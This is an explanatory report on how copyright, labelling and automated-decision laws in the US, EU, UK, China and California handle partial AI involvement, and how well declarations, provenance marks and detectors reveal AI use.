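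*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Its copyright registration covers the text and the arrangement but not the images, according to Mills (2026), *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Kashtanova had retouched some of the pictures, but the US Copyright Office found the changes to the heroine's lips too minor to qualify for copyright.

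*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is an image made entirely of AI output. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, generated a picture and then selected regions of it for AI to regenerate, about 35 times. The Office at first refused to register the image, but did so in January 2025 after seeing a recording of the process. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-made material, so a person can be the author of a composition without being the author of any of its parts.

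By May 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which applicants excluded AI-generated material, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), citing the Register of Copyrights' testimony to the Senate. In January 2025, the Office had put the number of registered works containing AI-generated material in the hundreds.

### Thaler, Allen and the question of prompts

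Courts have settled only the extreme case, in which no human is named as the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and listed his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The court reasoned that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and after the author's death a widow, widower or children can exercise certain rights.

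The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal only leaves the lower court's ruling in place, so Knobbe Martens' law firm commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in arguing that it "essentially applies this principle nationwide". Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in a later case. Thaler had also waived any claim to be the author himself, so the lower court did not decide how much human work is enough for copyright.

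That question is at issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an award at a state fair, by entering prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each prompt produced four images. He had the system generate variations of one image, chose one of the variations, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office accepted that his changes added some creative authorship and offered to register them if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image. He refused, and the Office rejected the application.

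The dispute is over whether writing prompts is more like operating a camera or commissioning an artist. Allen compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* case page. The Office compares him to a client. It cites a 1990 appeals court ruling that a home builder was not the author of architectural drawings, even though he supplied a thumbnail sketch and approved the result. In a 1991 case with the opposite outcome, a man who had a printer combine a set of maps could be the author of the composite, because he directed the work in specific detail and the printer only carried it out.

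The Office argues that, unlike that printer, Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions. Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from determine most of the picture. On this view, the 624 prompts count against Allen, because someone who controlled the result would not have needed so many. But a photographer can take 624 frames of a bird and keep one without losing her copyright. The Office's argument therefore has to rest on Allen's lack of control over each image, and the number of attempts is weak evidence of that.

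The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence and copyright* describes a broader criticism, that the Office requires a minimum of human creativity in photographs and music but sets a maximum on machine involvement in works made with AI. This criticism combines two separate tests. The Office applied its usual low bar for creativity to Allen's own edits, and they passed. The *de minimis* test only determines whether he has to exclude material from his claim, and it applies equally to a song that samples another recording. The comparison with photography is harder to answer, because photographers don't have to exclude what the camera contributed.

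The Beijing Internet Court took the opposite view of prompts in 2023. It held that a user owned the copyright in an image he had made with more than a hundred prompts, according to The TMCA's *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art*. The court found the picture original and the result of "intellectual achievement", as Chinese law requires. Allen wrote about six times as many prompts, but they gave him no copyright, so the two systems evidently disagree about what prompting is rather than how much of it is needed.

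Both sides in Allen's case had asked the judge to decide it without a trial, but it was still pending on 28 May 2026. That day, Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggested that the case might provide guidance on how much protection people can get.

### One booklet under all three rules

Suppose the reporter turns her work on the library into an illustrated booklet. She sells it through Amazon in the EU and the United States, prints her name and contact details in it as the responsible publisher, and applies for US registration. She made each part in a different way.

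| Part of the booklet | EU public label | Amazon | US registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword she wrote and fact-checked; AI corrected the grammar | No | AI-assisted: nothing to declare | Claim |
| Chapter AI drafted; she checked every fact and changed nothing | No | AI-generated: declare | Exclude |
| Chapter AI drafted; she rewrote every sentence but checked nothing | Yes | AI-generated: declare | Claim her rewriting, exclude the AI text that remains |
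| Realistic picture of the library's opening day, made from a prompt | Yes, as a deep fake | AI-generated: declare | Exclude |
| Cartoon made from a prompt; she repainted half of it | No, because nobody would think it real | AI-generated: declare | Claim the repainted half, exclude the rest |
| Her choice and order of texts and pictures | Not relevant | Not relevant | Claim, if creative |

The two AI-drafted chapters get opposite results under the EU labeling rule and US copyright law, while Amazon treats them alike. Fact-checking exempts a chapter from the EU label but gives the reporter no copyright, because nobody can own facts and approving someone else's wording does not make her its author. Rewriting gives her copyright in the new wording, but the chapter still needs the EU label unless it is also fact-checked.

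"A human worked on it afterwards" can mean several things, and a publisher who keeps a record for one rule may have the wrong record for another. The reporter needs evidence of what she checked for the EU, and evidence of what she changed, such as earlier drafts, for the Copyright Office. For Amazon, she only needs to remember who wrote the first version.

### Who would know

All three rules depend on facts that the author or publisher knows and others mostly do not, and the author tends to gain by reporting less AI use. Amazon's guidelines give her no advantage for declaring it. In copyright, excluding the AI-made parts from a registration shows competitors what they may be able to copy, while a registration without exclusions creates a presumption that she owns everything.

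The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. At that rate, the 7,000 claims that exclude AI material would be roughly one in two hundred of the applications since March 2023. Nobody knows how many of the other works contain more than a trivial amount of AI material, so this doesn't show how many applicants concealed AI use. But the Office's best-known discoveries of undisclosed AI use came from publicity. Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture's prize had made national news. He then described his prompts in general terms but refused to hand them over.

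The Copyright Office registered the whole of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022 without knowing how Kashtanova had made the pictures. After learning from social media posts that they came from Midjourney, it decided in February 2023 to cancel the certificate and issue a narrower one. The new certificate still covered Kashtanova's own contributions, so the only penalty for the omission was ending up with the registration that a full application would have produced. An applicant who expects the same outcome has little reason to disclose the use of AI.

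The consequences can be worse in a lawsuit. In a 2023 case that did not involve AI, a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. The Office cites the case in its filing against Allen, and the same reasoning could apply to undeclared AI material. Unlike the Office's examiners, anyone accused of copying a work also has a strong motive to find out how the owner made it.

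WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden character with a baseball bat that a young Indonesian man created in fifteen minutes with seven prompts. When the company representing him asked the makers of a hit video game to license the character, the makers went to court, arguing that nobody owns an AI-generated character. The company has not tried to register a US copyright. Instead, it countersued for trademark infringement, which lets it seek damages without first proving human authorship. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this a misuse of trademark law, though he thinks the character might qualify for copyright.

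Amazon's rule has no such opponent. The company enforces its guidelines with automated tools and human reviewers, and it can ask for more information about a book, reject it or remove it from sale. When it removes a title, it informs the author or publisher, who can appeal, so a removal for undeclared AI need not become public. A detector might raise suspicion, but detectors have difficulty with machine drafts that the author has heavily edited, which still count as AI-generated under Amazon's rule.

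In the EU, the publisher decides whether its own review was good enough, and readers see only that the article has no label. Fact-checking every article takes staff time, and a publisher can claim to have done it without consequence unless an authority investigates. The authority could not tell from the text, because a draft that passed a careful check without corrections is identical to one that an editor approved unread. It would need the newsroom's own evidence of who checked what, and when.

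## How anyone finds out how much AI was used

An authority that doubts a newspaper's account of how it made an article can check whether the newspaper declared its use of AI. It can also look for a provenance mark left by the software, either metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the content. If it finds neither, it can run a detector.

A declaration can cover everything the maker remembers, including who chose the facts, but it depends on honesty and a shared understanding of what must be declared. A provenance mark records that a particular tool worked on the file, provided the tool adds marks and the mark survives. A detector works without anyone's cooperation, but it gives only an estimate and has no record of the file's history. China's labelling system has relied on all three since 1 September 2025.

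### How Chinese platforms sort posts

Social media platforms in China check uploads for the hidden metadata that AI services must add. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how the platforms then sort posts. A post is *confirmed* AI content if its file carries the metadata, *declared* if there is no metadata but the user says that AI was involved, and *suspected* if there is neither but the platform's own tools find traces of AI. The platform must add a visible label to all three kinds of post.

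The categories therefore correspond to the mark, the declaration and the detector. They grade how sure the platform is that AI was used, not how much it was used. If the picture editor's AI tool writes metadata, her photograph of the library with one passer-by removed is "confirmed", and so is a portrait of someone who never existed. A wholly generated video that has lost its metadata is only "suspected".

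Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, explained in an official article of February 2026 that the drafters knew watermarks were more robust than metadata but judged them too complex for most small and medium-sized websites. The article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The metadata keeps information only about the last platform that distributed the file, to save costs. Yu also writes that the system does not oblige platforms to detect AI content, whereas Qian describes detection as a duty. Whether or not detection is a duty, China has set no standard for how much AI content a platform must catch.

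### What the official figures count

In the first four months, according to preliminary figures in Yu's article, the main AI services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and gave users more than a billion files containing AI labels. The main social media platforms added prominent notices to more than 220 million pieces of content.

These label counts show that large companies built labelling systems and put them into use in only four months. They do not show what share of AI content is labelled, because nobody knows how much unlabelled AI content there is. The 150 billion includes text, presumably including many chatbot answers that nobody posted. The 220 million may include human work that platforms labelled by mistake.

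The 220 million labels in four months come to about 1.8 million a day. Qian puts daily video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million, so even if every label had gone on a video, platforms would have labelled about 1.4% of them. Most of the rest may well be human work, so this isn't the share of AI-generated videos that were labelled. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, but that figure covers a whole year and includes unpublished clips, so it can't be used to calculate that share either.

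In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of internet users said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The body that ran the survey also issued the technical guidance for the labels, so it had an interest in a favourable result. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) cites a finding by a Xi'an Jiaotong University research team that the time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border investigation of AI-made fake news fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. Metadata is most useful for this kind of tracing because, if it is still there, it identifies the tool.

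Spot checks have been less encouraging. In February 2026 a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the lifestyle platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu), and real pictures with AI edits were particularly hard to deal with. In early June, Qian still found many unlabelled videos there and on WeChat. Both researchers could count only what looked like AI to them, so they too would have missed subtle edits.

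### Penalties, removed labels and false accusations

On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced action over AI labelling failures in three products from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Neither Jiang nor Xinhua mentions a fine or explains which labels were missing.

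The regulator acted here against tools that make and edit content, where it can check a label by using the product. Checking how well a social media platform finds unlabelled posts is much harder. Qian found that Dreamina had been adding a visible watermark to free users' output but not to paying users' output. This made commercial use of the exception for users who take over the duty to label. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it.

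Users can also pay someone to remove labels. Xinhua's reporters searched shopping and social media sites and found sellers openly advertising label removal, from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) for a basic tool to thousands of yuan for a bespoke service. These prices affect the notch, because someone willing to break the rule will not accept a label that costs more in lost viewers than removal plus the expected penalty. If removal costs 9.9 yuan and detection is patchy, labels mostly stay on the work of people who don't mind them.

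Ordinary saving and sharing can also remove metadata without anyone intending to deceive, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a person made something.

When content has no mark or declaration, platforms rely on detectors, which sometimes flag human work as AI-generated. According to Qian, many users of Rednote and the microblogging site Weibo complain that platforms flagged posts they had written themselves, following popular templates. Digital artists have found "may contain AI" notices on their own drawings, and some now livestream themselves at work as proof. Nobody has counted these cases, so it is unclear how often the errors happen. Wrongly flagged users can be penalized, since Rednote warns that it will restrict the reach of unlabelled AI posts and may suspend repeat offenders. Qian adds that false accusations encourage human creators to look for ways to avoid the label, which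 increases demand for the removal trade.

### What a mark records about an edited picture

Western companies use a different, more detailed kind of metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a cryptographically signed record to a file. The record can list what software did to the file and in what order, and the signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since. The signature does not prevent the whole record from being lost.

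Many tools label a picture's source using a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations. One term means that a camera captured the picture, and another, "trained algorithmic media", means that a generative model created it. A separate term covers composites that combine material from a generative model with other material. This is the closest there is to a standard label for mixed images, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. It applies both to a photograph in which AI filled in a speck of dust and to one in which AI replaced the speaker's face.

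Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in April 2024 that it would label images, video and audio "Made with AI" if the uploader declared AI use or the file carried an industry-standard mark. By June, photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, were complaining that the label had appeared on their real photographs. Meta acknowledged on 1 July that retouching tools had left these marks on pictures with only minor changes, and it changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, and kept it in view for content that AI had generated.

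The marks in these cases were correct, because the photographers had used tools with AI in them. Meta's mistake was to take a mark showing that a generative tool had been used on a file and label the picture "made with AI", which most people would take to mean something much stronger. The September change separated generated from edited pictures, but it still relied on marks that do not measure how much a picture was edited. A photograph with a swapped face could get the same half-hidden label as one with a cleaned-up sky, unless Meta judged it risky enough for the more prominent warning it reserves for seriously deceptive content.

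Unlike metadata, a watermark is part of the content. To watermark text, a model slightly favours certain words in a pattern that anyone with the right key can test for. The test is more reliable on longer texts, so the eighty-word library summary is hard to test. The watermark weakens as a person rewrites the text, so its strength gives some indication of how much of the machine's wording remains. It doesn't show whether the person checked the facts, or whether AI drafted an article itself or reworded the whole of a reporter's draft.

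### Detectors and partly edited pictures

Qian writes that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% when AI had edited only part of an authentic image. The figures match those in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026), but in that study the 91% was also for partly edited images.

The researchers built 30,000 sets of three pictures. Each set held a real photograph and two edited versions of it with the same AI-filled region. Many AI editing tools re-render the whole image while they fill in one part, which leaves faint traces everywhere. One edited version had these traces, and the other was identical to the original photograph outside the filled region.

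In tests of 1,000 images per service, the commercial detector Hive classified 91.4% of pictures correctly when the traces were present and 54.8% when they were not. Its competitor Sightengine went from 92.6% to 55.5%. Half of the pictures in such a test are real, so 55% is close to what guessing would achieve. Hive's accuracy fell because it caught only 10% of the edited pictures, down from 83%, while it still passed about 99% of the real photographs. The pictures it flagged as edited were still edited 94% of the time, so that figure alone would show little change.

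The detectors had mostly been responding to how the software processed the file, and hardly at all to the content AI invented. In a further test on a research detector, the team ran real photographs through the re-rendering step without adding anything, and the detector flagged about nine in ten of them as fake. This is nearly the opposite of what a rule based on how much AI changed would need. A harmless adjustment that re-renders the whole photograph can set off the detector, while removing a protester from outside the library may not.

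Better training helps only partly. B-Free, a detector designed to avoid such shortcuts, classified 81% of the harder pictures correctly overall, but only 56% of those where the edit covered a fifth of the image or less. About three-quarters of the edits in the collection were that small. People also did poorly, and the accuracy of 153 test participants fell from 63.8% to 56.2% once the traces were gone.

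Smaller tests had similar results. *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025) reports a manual check in which Hive caught 55 of 100 partly edited images. This 55% is the share of edited images caught, whereas the 55% in Nebioglu and colleagues' study is accuracy on real and edited images together. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues found that their chosen detector reacted to 142 of 368 locally edited photographs, and an earlier version of it to only 19.

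*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) includes 20 pairs of an original photograph and its AI edit, and tests whether detectors accept the original and reject the edit. For 17 pairs, most detector set-ups accepted both pictures. Some of the general-purpose AI models it tested also relied on marks rather than on the image itself. A GPT model rejected a picture of a train because it showed the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted it as plausible news footage when the watermark was out of view. A detector like this adds little to a labelling system, because it fails when the label is missing or hidden.

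### Detectors and polished text

Text detectors tend to make the opposite mistake and treat lightly edited text as if AI had written all of it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on about 14,400 AI-polished texts. They started with 300 texts that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They asked five language models to polish each one, either to a degree from "extremely minor" to "major" or by changing a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%, and discarded versions whose meaning had drifted.

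Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts. After extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, a small and old model, the commercial detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. When newer models did the polishing, the detectors flagged between 25% and 32% on average. More polishing did not reliably lead to more flags. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing. Another flagged 10.1% of texts when AI had been asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it had been asked to change 75%.

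Whether the flags on lightly polished texts are false positives, as Saha and Feizi call them, depends on the rule. The flags are correct under a rule that covers any use of AI, but wrong under the EU's exception for standard editing or Amazon's category of AI-assisted work. A yes-or-no detector has its own threshold for how much AI use to flag, and its users seldom know what that threshold is.

*EditLens* scores a text from 0 to 1 for how much AI edited it, instead of giving a yes or no. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the detection company Pangram, had AI models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original, then trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. To check the measure, they showed three experienced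 annotators pairs of edited texts and asked which text in each pair had been changed more by AI. The annotators' answers agreed moderately well with the measure.

EditLens separated human text from text with any AI involvement 94% of the time, compared with 81% for Pangram's own yes-or-no detector on the same test. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its score rose with the amount of polishing, while Pangram's scores stayed close to 0 or 1.

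Distance from the original is only one way to measure AI involvement, and it can miss AI use that a law regulates. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used does not change when AI only deletes text. If AI cut the library report to eighty words by keeping two of the reporter's sentences, that measure would record no editing, although the EU requires a hidden mark on summaries.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a successor to EditLens, separates how much of a text AI edited from how heavily AI edited it, which EditLens combines. It estimates for every word whether AI edited it and, if so, how heavily. The share of words edited is the scope *Q*, the average strength of those edits is the intensity *M*, and the overall score is *S* = *Q* × *M*. If AI lightly changed 80 words of a 100-word text, with an intensity of 0.25, *S* is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If AI instead inserted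 20 new words, with an intensity of 1, and left the other 80 alone, *S* is also 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The first text might be a grammar correction and the second might contain an invented quotation, but a law that set its limit at an overall score of 0.3 would treat them alike.

MixDetect is better at finding edited words than at estimating the extent of the changes. Given a randomly chosen edited word and an unedited one, it ranks them correctly about 88% of the time. Its estimates of how heavily AI had changed a replaced word had a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values. Like the measure in EditLens, it cannot assess deleted words, because they are no longer in the text.

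Its score falls when a person edits an AI draft. That makes sense for a measure of wording, but under Amazon's rule an edited AI draft still counts as AI-generated. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) comes closer to the distinction Amazon draws. Its detector, RACE, sorts text into four classes by who created it and who edited it, inferring the creator from the structure of the argument and the editor from the style of smaller units of text. RACE outperformed twelve other methods, but text by an author who takes over an AI's outline and writes every sentence herself would presumably be hard to classify.

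AI involvement in text also probably does not lie on one scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* compares 14 features of style in human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts. Generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text, and its words are spread more evenly. Edited text has only a little of this extra variety, and its words are spread slightly less evenly than in the human original. Editing therefore does not seem to produce a weaker version of the style of generated text, and a detector trained on generated text may rely on the wrong signs when applied to edited text.

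Commercial detectors have started to use levels as well. Pangram's version 3.0 has four, and its "light AI assistance" level covers translations as well as spelling and grammar corrections, according to The Decoder. The EU draws a similar line for its hidden mark, but Amazon does not. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy for AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues took 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran them through GPTZero. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, of which Pangram had labelled 108 AI-generated and GPTZero labelled them human. The sample left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, which would probably have produced more disagreement.

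### How many accusations are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most of the people it checks have done nothing wrong. Suppose a university runs a detector over 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and it wrongly flags 2% of the 900 human essays, or 18. The share of its flags that are wrong then depends on how many of the AI essays it catches.

| AI essays caught | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
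|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| 55% | 55 | 18 | 73 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 28 | 64% |

Every row includes 18 innocent students who were flagged, because their number depends only on the human essays. A weaker detector's flags are less trustworthy because it catches fewer of the students who cheated. Flags are also less trustworthy when fewer students cheat. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a detector that caught 9 of them would also flag about 20 human ones.

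Good detectors now wrongly flag far less than 2% of text written without AI. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran one on 18,467 abstracts submitted to journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 40, or 0.22%. At that rate, only two of the 900 students would be falsely accused.

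The problem comes from essays in the middle of the scale. Suppose 200 of the 900 students wrote their own essays and had AI correct the grammar, and the detector flags a quarter of these, in line with Saha and Feizi's results. If it still catches 90% of the AI essays, there are now 154 flags: 90 for AI essays, 50 for corrected ones and 14 for essays without any AI. With the same detector and the same essays, 14 flags (9%) are wrong if the university bans all use of AI, and 64 (42%) are wrong if it allows grammar correction.

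### What authors declare

Academic publishing is a good place to study declarations of AI use, because many journals require them and anyone can read them. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, which nearly always allowed its use but required authors to disclose it. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the researchers' estimate of AI content in that quarter was about 40 times as high. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

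The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough because it divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers, and because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements. Their method also cannot distinguish polishing from drafting, so some authors who disclosed nothing may have had nothing to declare under their journal's rules. He and Bu think authors may also be cautious about disclosing because they fear for their reputations. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, called failing to disclose "a lie" and told Bradford that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundaries.

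Before most of these papers appeared, Chemaya and Martin surveyed 271 academics for *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals* (2024). Most thought that using ChatGPT to correct grammar did not need reporting, but they disagreed about heavier rewriting. When the researchers had GPT correct the grammar of published abstracts, a leading detector often rated the results as probably AI-written. An author who followed the common norm in good faith could therefore be counted in the statistics as having hidden AI use.

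Studies of single publishers, where every author faces the same policy, also find a gap between detected and disclosed AI use. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, checked 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025. A detector flagged 195 articles as containing more than 10% AI-generated text, and only six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. Another nine articles disclosed AI help but were not flagged, and they may have contained too little AI-generated text to reach the 10% threshold. In the months before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles, most of them presumably by mistake.

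The AACR's journals require authors to disclose AI use at submission. The publisher's detector flagged 23% of the abstracts it received in 2024, yet fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). Evanko and Di Natale could not separate generated abstracts from translated or edited ones. They found that authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, which suggests that much of it was language help. Manuscripts with AI-generated text were also considerably more likely to be rejected before peer review. This does not prove that editors were punishing AI use, but it gives authors little encouragement to declare it.

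The way a publisher asks about AI use seems to greatly affect how often authors declare it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found declarations in 40% of papers accepted by the EMNLP conference in 2025 and 64% of those submitted to the ICLR conference for 2026. Norms in computer science may be more relaxed, but these rates are so far above the 0.43% in He and Bu's journals that a general reluctance to admit AI use cannot fully explain the low rate there.

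Disclosures do not necessarily become more useful as they become more common. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI had helped to design the research or when people had contributed little, but the statements they collected were mostly about polishing text and editing code. Respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements. Conference policies give authors little help, as only 35 of 65 leading conferences had one, and the policies of the four main professional societies do not specify what details a disclosure should contain.

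Declarations and detectors may also measure different things. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared the two in economics working papers up to October 2026, by which time about one paper in five disclosed AI use. A detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven of the disclosing papers, and about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed anything. Four in five of the disclosures that could be classified reported work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose, so most of the disclosing papers that went unflagged are not detector errors. Fourie declares in the paper that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Anthropic's Claude Fable edited it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. A detector might have flagged the prose, but it could not have shown which model did which task.

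## When a decision about a person counts as automated

Labelling rules depend on how an article or picture was made, while rules on automated decisions depend on how much software contributed to a choice about a person, such as whether to lend her money or invite her to a job interview. Software may make that choice alone, or a manager may read the whole file and only glance at a score. Legislators have drawn the line at different points between these extremes. The narrowest tests cover only decisions in which no human took a real part, and the widest cover any decision that the software's output could have changed.

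### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict her performance at work. The article covers only decisions that have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it or if she explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

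A bank cannot avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the software decides, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018. For a decision not to count as "solely" automated, the human must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider the relevant data.

The SCHUFA judgment dealt with software further removed from the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only an outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while the lenders made the decisions. The German court that heard her case found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

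On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal of credit properly. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that calculated the score, would have said that it had not made the decision, and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

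Under the ruling, the question of degree is how "strongly" the lender relies on the score. The "solely" condition is always met, because no human takes part in calculating a score. The Court did not say how heavy the reliance must be. A lender that follows the score in almost all cases is covered, but one that follows it in seven cases out of ten may not be. Even a high rate of agreement does not prove strong reliance, because a clerk who studies every file will also turn down most people with poor scores.

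Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought cases in which Dutch courts had to decide how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as solely automated. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that these were not solely automated decisions, because Uber said that employees had investigated the flags. The court did find that Ola made automated decisions when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid.

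The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the Uber ruling in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualified its employees to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers, so the court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. It also treated some everyday management by software as automated decision-making, including Uber's allocation of rides and Ola's fraud-likelihood scores. The two courts applied the same legal wording to the same events but reached different results because the appeal court expected Uber to prove what its reviewers had done.

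In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would replace the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract condition even where a human could have taken the decision. But it would keep the words "based solely on automated processing", so the test for which decisions count as automated would stay the same. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal, and the existing wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

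### "No meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

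This mostly writes the regulators' reading of "solely" into law, so it may not cover many more decisions. The rules for solely automated decisions changed more. Since February 2026, organisations in the UK no longer have to show that a contract, a law or consent permits such a decision, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and offer human intervention.

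### "Substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) set out what a human must do to count as involved in a decision. The state's privacy regulator adopted them in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

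Under this test, a decision counts as automated if the reviewer sees only the score, even if she is conscientious, understands the score and has the authority to overrule it.

The regulator's draft of November 2024 also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which meant using its output as a key factor in them. That wording would have covered a recruiter who read every application and gave a software score serious weight, but the final wording does not. In May 2025 the agency's staff estimated that revising the draft would exclude about 90% of the businesses it had covered and cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million. Those figures overstate the effect of dropping "substantially facilitate" alone, because the revisions also removed behavioural advertising from the rules.

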